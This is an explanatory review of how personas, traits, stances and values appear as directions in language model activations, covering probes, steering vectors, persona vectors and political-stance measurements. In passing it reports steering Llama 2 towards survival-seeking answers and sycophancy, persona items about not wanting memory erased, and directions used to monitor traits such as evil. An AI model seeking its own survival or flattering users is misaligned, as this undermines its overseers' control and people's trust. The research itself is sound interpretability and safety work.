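# Geometry of persona and value concepts in language model representations

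## What does it mean for a persona or a value to have a direction?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do this it computes long lists of numbers, and anyone with access to the model's internals can record each list and treat it as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points shift in regular ways when the model plays a pirate instead of its usual helpful assistant, or defends a tax instead of attacking it. Researchers who study persona and value geometry measure the directions of these shifts, the angles between the directions, and how tightly points of one kind cluster. They do this partly because engineers can use a direction that tracks a trait to monitor the trait while the model runs, and can try to reduce the trait by moving the points along that direction.

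### From a text to a point

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) illustrates the steps with the word "cat". A tokenizer converts the word to a number, such as 1777. The model uses that number to look up a vector, a list of numbers learned during training (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta). A stack of layers then revises the vector. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network processes the result at that position alone. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, such as "sleeps", adds it to the text and repeats the process.

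Each layer adds its output to the vector it received rather than overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream, which *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes as a single high-dimensional space in which the vector moves from layer to layer. Here, an activation is that vector at one layer for one token. Because attention mixes in information from earlier words, "bank" has a different activation after "river" than after "savings".

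A model with 32 layers produces 1,600 activations for a passage of 50 tokens, one for each token at each layer. To represent the whole passage as one point, a researcher has to choose a layer. They then either take the activation at a single token, often the last, or average over many tokens, and these choices can affect the result.

### Persona, stance and value

A persona, as the word is used here, is whatever character the model is portraying at the moment, including the default Assistant. For example, a model that writes "I have kept this lighthouse for forty years, and the sea still frightens me" is portraying a lighthouse keeper. Most researchers who measure personas use the word this way. Beckmann and Butlin use it more narrowly, for stable, recurring profiles that an observer can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026)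 propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns to predict ordinary text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

A stance is a position on an issue, as in "The government should admit more refugees." A value is what someone treats as important, as in "Looking after people in danger matters more than our own comfort." *Value Drifts* (2025) defines a stance as the explicit position a model takes in answer to one value-laden prompt, and measures the model's value on a topic by averaging the probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition over many such prompts. By that measure, a model that mostly supports immigration has a pro-immigration value.

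This is convenient to compute, but it hides the difference between a stance and the value behind it. Two people may both want more refugees admitted, one out of compassion and the other because the economy needs workers. An experiment that finds a direction for "pro-immigration" has therefore found a stance direction, and connecting it with compassion or any other value takes further evidence.

### The linear representation hypothesis

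Most of this research rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and its strength to the distance along that direction. The idea goes back to word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. The term spread much later. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used it by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

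As a formula, in the version that *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives, an activation h is a sum:

h = b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each v is the direction of one concept, and each x is the strength of that concept in the current text. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), describes the core of the idea as two properties, that concepts combine by addition and that a concept grows more intense as its vector grows longer. If kindness and formality both have directions, a kind and formal letter should sit at roughly the sum of the two, and a very kind letter should sit further along the kindness direction.

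All concepts work this way under the strong version of the hypothesis, and some do under the weak version. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that models place the days of the week around a circle, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the circle behaves like seven separate states with nothing meaningful in between. A direction's meaning can also change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. As the conversation went on, true and false answers to questions about the topic under discussion switched sides.

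The strong version is almost certainly false, then, and Lee and colleagues point out that hardly anything could refute the weak one, since a defender can always reply that the failed concept was not among the "some". They want every claim to name the model, the layer, the concept and the dataset, and one of their examples shows why. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes, which are classifiers with one flat boundary, on a small model that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes for black against white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. The information was in linear form, but under a different description from the one a human observer would try first. The same could happen with "left-wing" or "evil", which are human categories that a model may divide differently.

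Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that are often conflated: that a concept can be read from the activations, and that the model uses the concept to produce its answer. A probe can show only the first, so testing the second requires changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes to match.

### Dot products, cosines and principal components

As a two-dimensional example, let v = (4, 3) be a concept's vector and h = (5, 0) an activation. Their dot product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, 4 × 5 + 3 × 0 = 20. Both vectors have length 5. Dividing the dot product by the length of v gives the projection of h onto v, 20/5 = 4, which is how far h extends in v's direction. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, 20/25 = 0.8, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. Doubling h to (10, 0) doubles the projection but doesn't change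 the cosine similarity. The vector (−3, 4) is perpendicular to v, so their dot product and cosine similarity are both 0.

Under the hypothesis, projecting an activation onto a concept's direction measures how much of that concept it contains, but the measurement is accurate only when the other active concepts lie at right angles to that direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates the problem with "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" points along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), and a text contains two units of cat and one of happy. Its activation is (2.6, 0.8). Projecting onto the cat direction gives 2.6 instead of 2, because "happy" contributes 0.6. Taking the dot product with a different vector, (1, −0.75), gives the correct value of 2. So the vector that best measures a concept can differ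 from the vector that adds it to an activation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the two are different kinds of mathematical object.

Yao and colleagues raise a second difficulty, which is that angles depend on the choice of coordinates. Stretching the first axis of the example tenfold turns the perpendicular vectors (4, 3) and (−3, 4) into (40, 3) and (−30, 4), which have a cosine of −0.98. Every concept that could be read with a flat boundary before the stretch can still be read with one afterwards. A cosine is therefore informative about a model only if the model's own coordinates are the right ones to measure in. Inside the attention step, engineers can rescale some of the vectors without changing any output, so cosines there are arbitrary. This particular rescaling doesn't affect the residual stream, which is one reason to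 measure there.

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a set of points by finding the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. For the four points (8, 6), (−8, −6), (−3, 4) and (3, −4), the first principal component runs along (4, 3) and accounts for 80% of the variance, while the horizontal axis accounts for only 58%. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred personas, PCA can show whether a handful of directions account for most of the variation. It doesn't label those directions, so any name is a researcher's interpretation, based on which personas lie at either end.

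### What chance alone produces

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, whereas two arrows drawn at random on a sheet of paper often point roughly the same way. If we rotate the space so that one vector of length 1 lies along the first axis, its cosine with a second, random vector of length 1 is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical cosine therefore has size 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this as 0.051 for 384 dimensions, which is about three degrees from a right angle. For d = 4096 it is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is less than one degree from a right angle. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives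 the full distribution of such angles, including the most extreme ones in a large set.

Two unrelated vectors thus have a small cosine by default, so finding a small cosine is weak evidence of anything. Park and colleagues had reported that the vectors of concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are close to perpendicular. As Lee and colleagues recount, later work weakened this claim by observing that even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions.

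In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 is about thirteen times the typical chance value. A hundred random directions form 4,950 pairs, and the largest cosine among them would be only about 0.06. The overlap is modest in that only 4% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. But pushing the activation 10 units along the first direction also moves it 2 units along the second, which may be enough to noticeably change the model's behaviour.

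The figure of 0.016 applies only if the vectors could have pointed in any direction. If they all lie within the same 100 dimensions, the typical chance cosine rises to 0.1, and a cosine of 0.2 is much weaker evidence of a relationship. Shuffling the labels in the actual data and recomputing the cosines gives a better baseline.

Near-perpendicularity also explains how a model could have directions for far more concepts than it has dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that if only a few concepts are active in any one text, the number of dimensions needed to store and linearly read them all grows with the logarithm of the total number of concepts.

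### Steering and fine-tuning

If a concept has a direction, adding that direction to an activation should add the concept. Steering does this while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is the concept's direction, and the number α sets how far the activation h moves along it; a negative α moves h the opposite way. When v has length 1, the projection of the activation onto v rises by exactly α. With v = (0.8, 0.6), h = (5, 0) and α = 5, the activation moves to (9, 3) and its projection onto v goes from 4 to 9. In a well-known 2024 demonstration, Anthropic researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. The arithmetic gives only the new activation. Later layers still process it, so the effect on the model's output has to be found by experiment.

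Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, by training the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Weights normally stay the same after training, so the change affects every later conversation. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one a judge preferred. Some preference methods first train a separate model to score answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips that step and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

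Fine-tuning can have the same effect as steering. Beckmann and Butlin note that a simple fine-tuning add-on can learn to add one constant vector to the residual stream, and that if this vector points along an existing persona direction, the fine-tuned model is equivalent to a permanently steered one. Measurements of directions might therefore predict what fine-tuning does.

### Four measurable properties

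How well directions describe personas and values depends on four measurable properties: separability, shared components, independence and spread.

Separability is how well a single flat boundary divides activations that carry a concept from activations that carry its opposite. A score near 100% on new examples means that some direction distinguishes the two, but that direction may track something that accompanies the concept in the data, such as a difference in tone, rather than the concept itself.

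A shared component is a part that the vectors of many concepts have in common. Suppose three personas have the vectors (10, 1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, −1, −1). Every pair has a cosine above 0.97, so the three look almost identical. Centring, which means subtracting their average of (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1). The first two are now perpendicular, and the third points partly away from both. But centring also makes the vectors add up to zero. As a result, three centred vectors of similar length are about 120 degrees apart, with cosines near −0.5, even if the personas are unrelated.

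Whether two directions are independent depends on what remains after their common part is removed. If they are close to perpendicular, moving the activation along one barely changes its position along the other. If the directions for politeness and flattery overlap, steering a model towards politeness may also make it more flattering.

Spread is how far the examples of one concept scatter around their mean and the shape they form, which may be curved. For example, two bell-shaped clusters might have means 2 units apart, with a boundary halfway between them. About 2% of the examples fall on the wrong side if their standard deviation along the line joining the means is 0.5, but about 37% do if it is 3. The means and the direction from one to the other are the same in both cases.

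## How are these directions measured, and does the method change the answer?

Researchers compute a direction for a concept such as evil or generosity from text, using one of several procedures. Vectors from different procedures often steer a model about equally well, but the angles between them can be large, even for the same concept and model. These differences complicate any claim about how two personas are related.

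### Subtracting one average from another

The simplest procedure is the difference of means: average the activations on examples of a concept, average those on examples of its opposite, and subtract. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with two-option questions. One such question asks whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. To find a direction for impatience, a researcher makes two copies, ends one with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer, and runs the model on both. The activation at the first letter minus the activation at the second gives one difference. The vector is the average over hundreds of questions:

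v = (1/n) Σ [a(question, fitting letter) − a(question, other letter)]

The two copies differ in a single token, so the rest of the question largely cancels out. The effect of the letter cancels only if "A" and "B" are the fitting answer equally often. If "A" instead of "B" always shifts the activation by t, and "A" is the fitting answer in a fraction p of the questions, the average still contains (2p − 1)t, which is zero for p = 0.5 and 0.2t for p = 0.6.

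Panickssery and colleagues found that activations in Llama 2 7B Chat always separated by answer letter, but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, the separation by behaviour appeared abruptly between layers 9 and 10. To choose a layer, they steered at each one in turn and measured the effect on 50 new questions. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best. In the 13B model, adding the survival-seeking vector at layer 13 raised the average probability of the survival-seeking answer from 0.35 to 0.63, but adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

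Some concepts have no obvious opposite. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute, which is to subtract the average of the whole dataset. This shortens the vector but keeps its direction when the dataset contains only the concept and its opposite. Including many other things changes the direction too, so "pirate minus the average of 200 characters" is a different vector from "pirate minus Assistant".

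### Probe weights, dictionary features and trained vectors

A linear probe takes the same labelled activations and returns the flat boundary that best divides them. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) includes the probe's weight vector, which is perpendicular to that boundary, among its steering vectors. This vector can point somewhere quite different from the difference of means, because a probe also takes account of scatter. For one kind of probe, linear discriminant analysis, Braun gives the formula

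w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two means and Σ describes the scatter around them. Suppose the means differ by (4, 1), and the examples have a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. Dividing each coordinate by its variance gives w = (0.25, 4), which is 72 degrees away from (4, 1). If both clusters are bell-shaped, a boundary perpendicular to w misclassifies about 13% of examples, against about 30% for a boundary perpendicular to the difference of means. But adding (4, 1) to every point of one cluster moves its mean onto the other's, and adding w does not. As with "cat" and "happy" earlier, the best vector for reading a concept needn't be the best one for adding it.

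Probes can also fit accidents of the sample. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained probes on fewer examples than an activation has coordinates, and every probe separated its training examples perfectly. On new examples from one set of science questions, they scored only 0.61 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Researchers can also replace a probe's weights with the pattern of activations that correlates with its output. *SwordBench* (2026), a comparison of extraction methods in image models, includes this option.

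A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on unlabelled activations. It learns a large dictionary of vectors and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A researcher looks at which texts make an entry active and picks the entry that matches the concept. This is how researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge direction. Several entries may be relevant, so one method in *SwordBench* trains a classifier on how strongly each entry is active, then adds up the entries' vectors, each multiplied by its classifier weight. The resulting direction depends on both the dictionary and the labelled examples used to train the classifier.

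All of these procedures find a vector first and test its effect afterwards. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, reversed the order because they doubted that the letter of a forced-choice answer captures a behaviour. In one example, a user who has found buried gold asks whether to secretly keep it. They appended the answer letter for keeping it, added the CAA vector for wealth-seeking, and let Llama 2 7B Chat continue. The model still recommended honesty, so the activation at the letter reflected a choice that the continuation didn't follow.

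Their method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), uses questions with two full answers, one showing the target behaviour (T) and one the opposite (O). The model's weights stay fixed. The vector v starts at zero, and gradient descent adjusts it to reduce a loss borrowed from DPO:

loss = −log σ( dβ [ log(P′(T)/P(T)) − log(P′(O)/P(O)) ] )

Here P is the probability the unsteered model gives an answer, P′ is the probability after adding dv to the activations, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scale factor. The sign d is randomly set to +1 or −1, so training requires v to promote the behaviour and −v to promote its opposite. With d = β = 1, a vector that doubles the probability of T and halves that of O lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.22. The loss does not require v to point from one cluster of activations to the other.

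Vectors trained against the model's output by gradient descent don't always steer better than vectors made by subtracting averages. Nguyen and colleagues tried two methods of each kind to get models to admit in their written reasoning that they had seen a hint. In Gemma 3 12B, the only one of three models that responded reliably, all four methods raised the rate of admission on a general-knowledge test by 24 to 28 percentage points.

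### From a trait description to a persona vector

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the difference of means, so that a researcher needs to supply only the name of a trait and a description of it. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model writes five pairs of opposing instructions, a set of questions and a scoring guide. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) prints a prompt for this purpose, in which one instruction for "impolite" demands harsh answers and its partner demands respectful ones. The questions must not openly ask for the trait.
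2. The model under study answers the questions twice, once with the instruction to show the trait as its system prompt (text that comes before the conversation and tells the model how to behave) and once with the opposing instruction. Twenty questions and five instructions give 100 combinations on each side.
3. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers discard answers that didn't follow their instruction.
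4. For each remaining answer, they average the activations over all its tokens. They then average over the answers on each side and subtract.
5. This gives one vector per layer, and the researchers choose a layer. Chen and colleagues found that middle to late layers work best for steering.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the procedure for use on OLMo-3 7B before the model had learned to follow instructions. They replaced the system prompt with a description of a character named Alex, and the questions with openings such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". For the evil trait, they also tried two other methods, one using dialogues and the other short stories.

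The three resulting vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another. Each still raised the model's evil score, by an average of 10 to 13 points from a baseline of under 2, but the kind of evil differed. The vector from descriptions produced more attacks by characters whose pride had been hurt, while the vector from dialogues produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism. So at least part of the angle between the vectors corresponded to a difference in behaviour that a single evil score doesn't measure.

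### The Anthropic Persona dataset

Many of the measurements in later sections use ready-made statements instead of generated answers. Perez and colleagues (2022) had a language model write these statements for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. The resulting Persona dataset covers 135 behaviours, each with 500 statements that fit the persona and 500 that don't. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) quotes "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect" as an example for agreeableness. The model under study answers yes or no to the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" The answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so the effect of the answer word cancels out, as with the letters above.

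The common format makes it easier to compare personas, because differences in layout or sample size can't explain why two vectors differ. The datasets also contain enough statements to give stable averages. Braun tested 36 datasets from the same collection and found that for most of them, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs.

The dataset is weaker evidence about character. A model may agree that kindness matters and then write a cruel reply. Its activations may also reflect that a sentence it is reading is cruel, even when the model isn't portraying anyone cruel. Single sentences can't show whether a persona lasts through a long conversation, or which value a model acts on when two conflict. And since a language model wrote the statements, they contain its stereotypes and the phrases it uses often. A direction that separates the two sets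 of 500 could partly reflect those phrases. Testing on held-out statements wouldn't reveal this, because the same model wrote them too.

### Seven prompts for one behaviour

The procedures above differ in where they record the activation and in how similar the two compared texts are. CAA compares two nearly identical texts at one token. The persona-vector procedure compares whole answers, so its vectors can include differences in length, vocabulary and tone that accompany the trait.

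Braun varied such choices in Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. Each prompt used one or more of three elements, giving seven combinations: an instruction at the start to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples at the start, and a forced answer at the end. For each combination and each of the 36 datasets, he computed a vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions.

The cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Token position explains some of this variation. With a forced answer, the activation comes from a point where the model is about to write whatever follows the answer, such as a closing bracket, whereas without one the model is about to choose the answer. Sample size can't explain the variation, because vectors from different samples of 200 or more pairs with the same prompt type had cosines above 0.99.

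No prompt type steered consistently better than the others, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy to steer with the rest. For many pairs of types, the correlation across datasets was above 0.8. Braun concludes that the prompts give different linear approximations of one underlying, probably non-linear representation. His results for individual questions fit this less well, because the correlations were much more mixed, and vectors from five worked examples alone correlated negatively with several other types. Vectors with similar average effects therefore affected different questions. All the test questions used the forced-answer layout, which may have favoured vectors made from prompts in that layout.

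### Why good steering doesn't single out one vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour could never single out one correct vector. Their argument uses the Jacobian, a table of numbers J that gives the approximate change in each of the model's outputs when each coordinate of the activation changes slightly. Adding αv to the activation changes the outputs by about αJv. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

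J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and no output can distinguish v + v₀ from v. The vectors with Jv₀ = 0 form the null space of J. As a small example, take an activation with two coordinates and a single output equal to their sum. The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) both raise the output by 2, although they are perpendicular. Their difference, (2, −2), lies in the null space.

If the null space contains even one direction, infinitely many vectors steer identically. But a real model may not have an exact null space. It has tens of thousands of outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary, and only a few thousand coordinates, so every direction could affect at least one output. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that few directions matter in practice. They found that activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 directions in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 coordinates. This is weak support,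 since 200 points can't vary along more than 199 directions in any model. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may also have a strong effect. And J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may affect another.

Their main experiment covers five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They computed a difference of means v from 50 pairs, then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. They steered the models with both the original and the altered vector on 100 new prompts, and automatic classifiers scored the answers for each trait. The scores for the two versions differed by about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Researchers conventionally treat differences below 0.2 as negligible. How much this result shows depends on the length of v, because if v were 5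 units long, the added vector would turn it by only 11 degrees.

They also compared v with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines ran from −0.54 to 0.32, and the trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. A principal component has no natural sign, so *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, flips it if the positive examples lie at its negative end. Without that step, −0.54 could just as well have been +0.54. Both experiments compare one steered model with another, so a small difference in trait scores could also mean that neither vector had much effect.

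A further test is evidence against the idea that the random vectors lie in the null space. This time Venkatesh and Kurapath made the perpendicular vector as long as v and measured the raw scores that the model gives to every possible next token. Adding the perpendicular vector changed these scores 85% to 105% as much as v did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. A vector in the null space would have barely changed them. They stress that the change was 27% to 53% smaller than when they replaced v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v moves the activation about 1.4 times as far as adding a perpendicular vector does. That difference in distance alone would make the change from adding a vector about 29% smaller, which is close to the 27% to 33% found in Qwen.

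These objections don't refute the mathematical point that a vector can steer well without being the model's own direction for the trait. The experiments support a weaker claim, that many vectors score similarly on a coarse measure of one trait while also changing other things about the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath name three assumptions that could each narrow the choice to one vector: the underlying traits vary independently, only a few are active at a time, or the right vector works the same way across different kinds of text. They didn't test whether any of these recovers a unique direction, but they repeated the perturbation experiment on new topics and genres to see whether the two versions stayed equivalent. For truthfulness and agreeableness, the gap between the versions reached about 0.7 standard deviations even on the original kind of prompt, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

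### What an angle between two vectors can mean

The difference of means is still well defined as a calculation. Once a researcher has fixed the model, examples, token position and layer, averaging gives exactly one vector, and the angle between two such vectors describes how the model's activations differ on those examples. To draw a conclusion about how the model represents two personas, the researcher also needs to know how much a vector's direction changes when only the method changes. The table gives cosines between vectors that stand for the same concept in the same model.

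| What changed | Cosine | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Which 200–500 question pairs | above 0.99 | Braun |
| Which judge model scored the answers | about 0.93 or higher | Moskvoretskii and colleagues |
| The model's own reasoning or templated text | 0.80 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Description, dialogue or story | below 0.5 | Moskvoretskii and colleagues |
| Prompt type | 0.07 to 0.86 | Braun |
| Difference of means or principal component | −0.54 to 0.32 | Venkatesh and Kurapath |

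Suppose one procedure gives vectors for evil and impoliteness with a cosine of 0.45. This is far above chance, so the two vectors overlap in these activations. But the cosine doesn't show that the model represents evil and impoliteness separately, because two vectors for evil, one extracted from descriptions and the other from dialogues, overlap by about the same amount.

A shared procedure can also make unrelated traits look similar. If the prompt format adds the same vector of length 1 to two perpendicular trait vectors of length 1, and the added vector is perpendicular to both, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. Centring removes an added component that is the same in every trait vector, but not one that varies between traits.

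Comparisons within one procedure are safer, such as a finding that the direction for evil is closer to the one for impoliteness than to the one for humour. They are more convincing if the order stays the same with a different prompt format or token position. A later section describes a case in which the choice of method changes how values appear to be arranged. For predicting behaviour, a small angle is more informative than a large one. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 should steer almost identically, unless the model is unusually sensitive to the small difference between them. Two perpendicular vectors may have unrelated effects, but they may also have similar ones, such as both making the model more evil.

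## Can a straight boundary separate a trait or stance from its opposite?

Two sets of activations are linearly separable if some vector w and number b make w·h + b positive for every activation h in the first set and negative for every activation in the second. The boundary is the flat surface where w·h + b is zero. Real examples usually overlap a little, so researchers report how close the sets come to being separable. They can often find a boundary easily, but have more trouble determining which difference between the sets it reflects.

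### Measuring the gap

Projecting every activation onto one direction gives one number per example. The discriminability index d′ is the gap between the two average projections, divided by their pooled spread:

d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the two averages, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations. If agreeable statements average 7 along some direction, disagreeable ones average 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1.5, then d′ = 3/1.5 = 2. Many papers call this quantity Cohen's d.

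For bell-shaped clusters with equal spread, a boundary halfway between the averages classifies 84% of examples correctly when d′ is 2, 98% when it is 4 and 99.9% when it is 6. Accuracy therefore barely differs between well-separated concepts, while d′ keeps rising with separation. But d′ depends on the direction onto which the examples are projected. In the previous section's example, where the means differ by (4, 1), d′ is about 1.1 along the difference of means and 2.2 along the probe's weight vector. A third measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random positive example projects further along the direction than a random negative one. It is 0.5 at chance and about 0.92 when d′ is 2. A later section tests whether d′ predicts steering.

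### Why perfect separation can mean very little

On a sheet of paper, a straight line can divide any three points however we label them, unless the points lie on one line. With four points this can fail, for example when opposite corners of a square share a label. In general, a flat boundary in d dimensions can fit any labelling of d + 1 points, barring special alignments. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, it can fit any labelling of 4,097 examples. A probe trained on the 1,000 statements for one behaviour in the Persona dataset could therefore separate them perfectly even if the labels were random.

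A probe has to be scored on examples outside its training set, preferably on different subject matter. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how strongly a model prefers a task, as measured by its choices between pairs of tasks. In Gemma 3 27B, predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured preferences. When they held out each of 14 topics in turn and tested on it, the correlation was still 0.83. In Qwen 3.5 122B, the correlation dropped from 0.94 for new tasks to 0.87 for held-out topics.

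Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure gives an estimate of the score to expect by chance. This check matters most when researchers try many probes and report the best. If 1,024 probes each guessed at random on 500 new texts, the best would score about 57%.

Neutral texts on the same topics provide another check, since a probe for a stance shouldn't place them firmly on either side. *Clash of Languages* (2026) focuses on these texts. For each combination of model, language and topic, it trains a probe on 10 texts arguing for a position and 10 arguing against it, then uses the probe to place 10 neutral texts between them. Separating the training texts isn't evidence that the probe has found the stance, because 20 examples are separable under any labelling. Human readers who hadn't seen the scores put the neutral texts in the same order, which is better evidence. The probes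 use text embeddings, vectors from a separate model that summarises passages, so they measure the slant of the text and not the state of the model that wrote it.

### Some concepts separate further than others

In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) plotted Llama 2 7B's activations for statements from the Persona dataset. Statements for and against agreeableness are further apart in their plots than those for and against total utilitarianism, the view that the best action produces the greatest sum of well-being. They also ranked five other behaviours by how distinct each was from its opposite. Average utilitarianism was the least distinct, the wish not to have one's memory erased came fourth, and Buddhism was the most distinct. Vocabulary may explain part of this order, since statements of Buddhist belief often use words that their opposites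 lack.

The plots come from UMAP, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close but doesn't keep larger distances to scale. A gap twice as wide on the page needn't be twice as wide in the model. Im and Li instead calculate with the distance between the two means in the original space, which they call preference distinguishability and connect with the speed of fine-tuning. Unlike d′, this distance doesn't account for spread. For example, means 4 units apart with a standard deviation of 4 give a d′ of 1, while means 2 units apart with a standard deviation of 0.5 give a d′ of 4.

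### Party and ideology

The largest political dataset has 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress from 2016 to 2023. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activation at the last token of each tweet and trained a probe at every layer to predict the author's party. The AUC was close to chance in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and changed little afterwards. At layer 18, the AUC was 0.945 (0.935 on held-out tweets in cross-validation) and Cohen's d was 1.94. When asked directly for the party, the model was right only 64.4% of the time. The tweets far outnumber the activation's coordinates, so the probe can't have fitted arbitrary labels.

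The difference of means at the same layer reached an AUC of only 0.715. Tam infers that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but a single direction could produce the same gap if tweets also vary widely along the difference of means for unrelated reasons, as in the two-dimensional example.

To test whether the direction affects what the model writes, Tam intervened at layer 18 on 150 prompts. Ablation removes the activation's projection onto the probe direction ω, which has length 1:

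h′ = h − (h·ω)ω

Amplification instead pushes the activation towards one party by 15–30% of its length. When pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage, and when pushed right, with "a nightmare for taxpayers" and an invented quotation from a Republican congressman. The effects on other prompts were less predictable. Both pushes produced opposition to repealing Obamacare, and the leftward push produced an attack on enlarging the Supreme Court, attributed to Barack Obama. After ablation, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but gave a conservative verdict on Medicare for All. Tam calls the changes systematic, but gives no success rate and no comparison with a random push of the same size. The examples therefore show that the direction can change a verdict, but not how reliably it does so or how much of the effect is specific to that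 direction.

Probes can also be trained on single attention heads, the parallel units that carry out a model's attention steps. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) trained one on each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts. The best head reached an accuracy of 0.90, far higher than chance would produce even in the best of 1,024 heads. They then steered 256 heads along the difference of means while the model took the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions. The model's English answers moved towards the intended side under all 11 wordings of the instructions.

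The English vectors also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that the directions aren't tied to English words. But steering had large side effects in some languages. In Turkish, steering in the liberal direction at the same strength raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62.

A single left–right axis may be too coarse, since a party can be nationalist and still favour redistribution. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used four axes: equality against market, globe against nation, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. GPT-4o wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each of 970 news headlines. In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, probes averaged 92–96% accuracy at their best layers. Accuracy ranged from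 64% to 92% for the difference of means, and from 50% (chance) to 84% for the first principal component.

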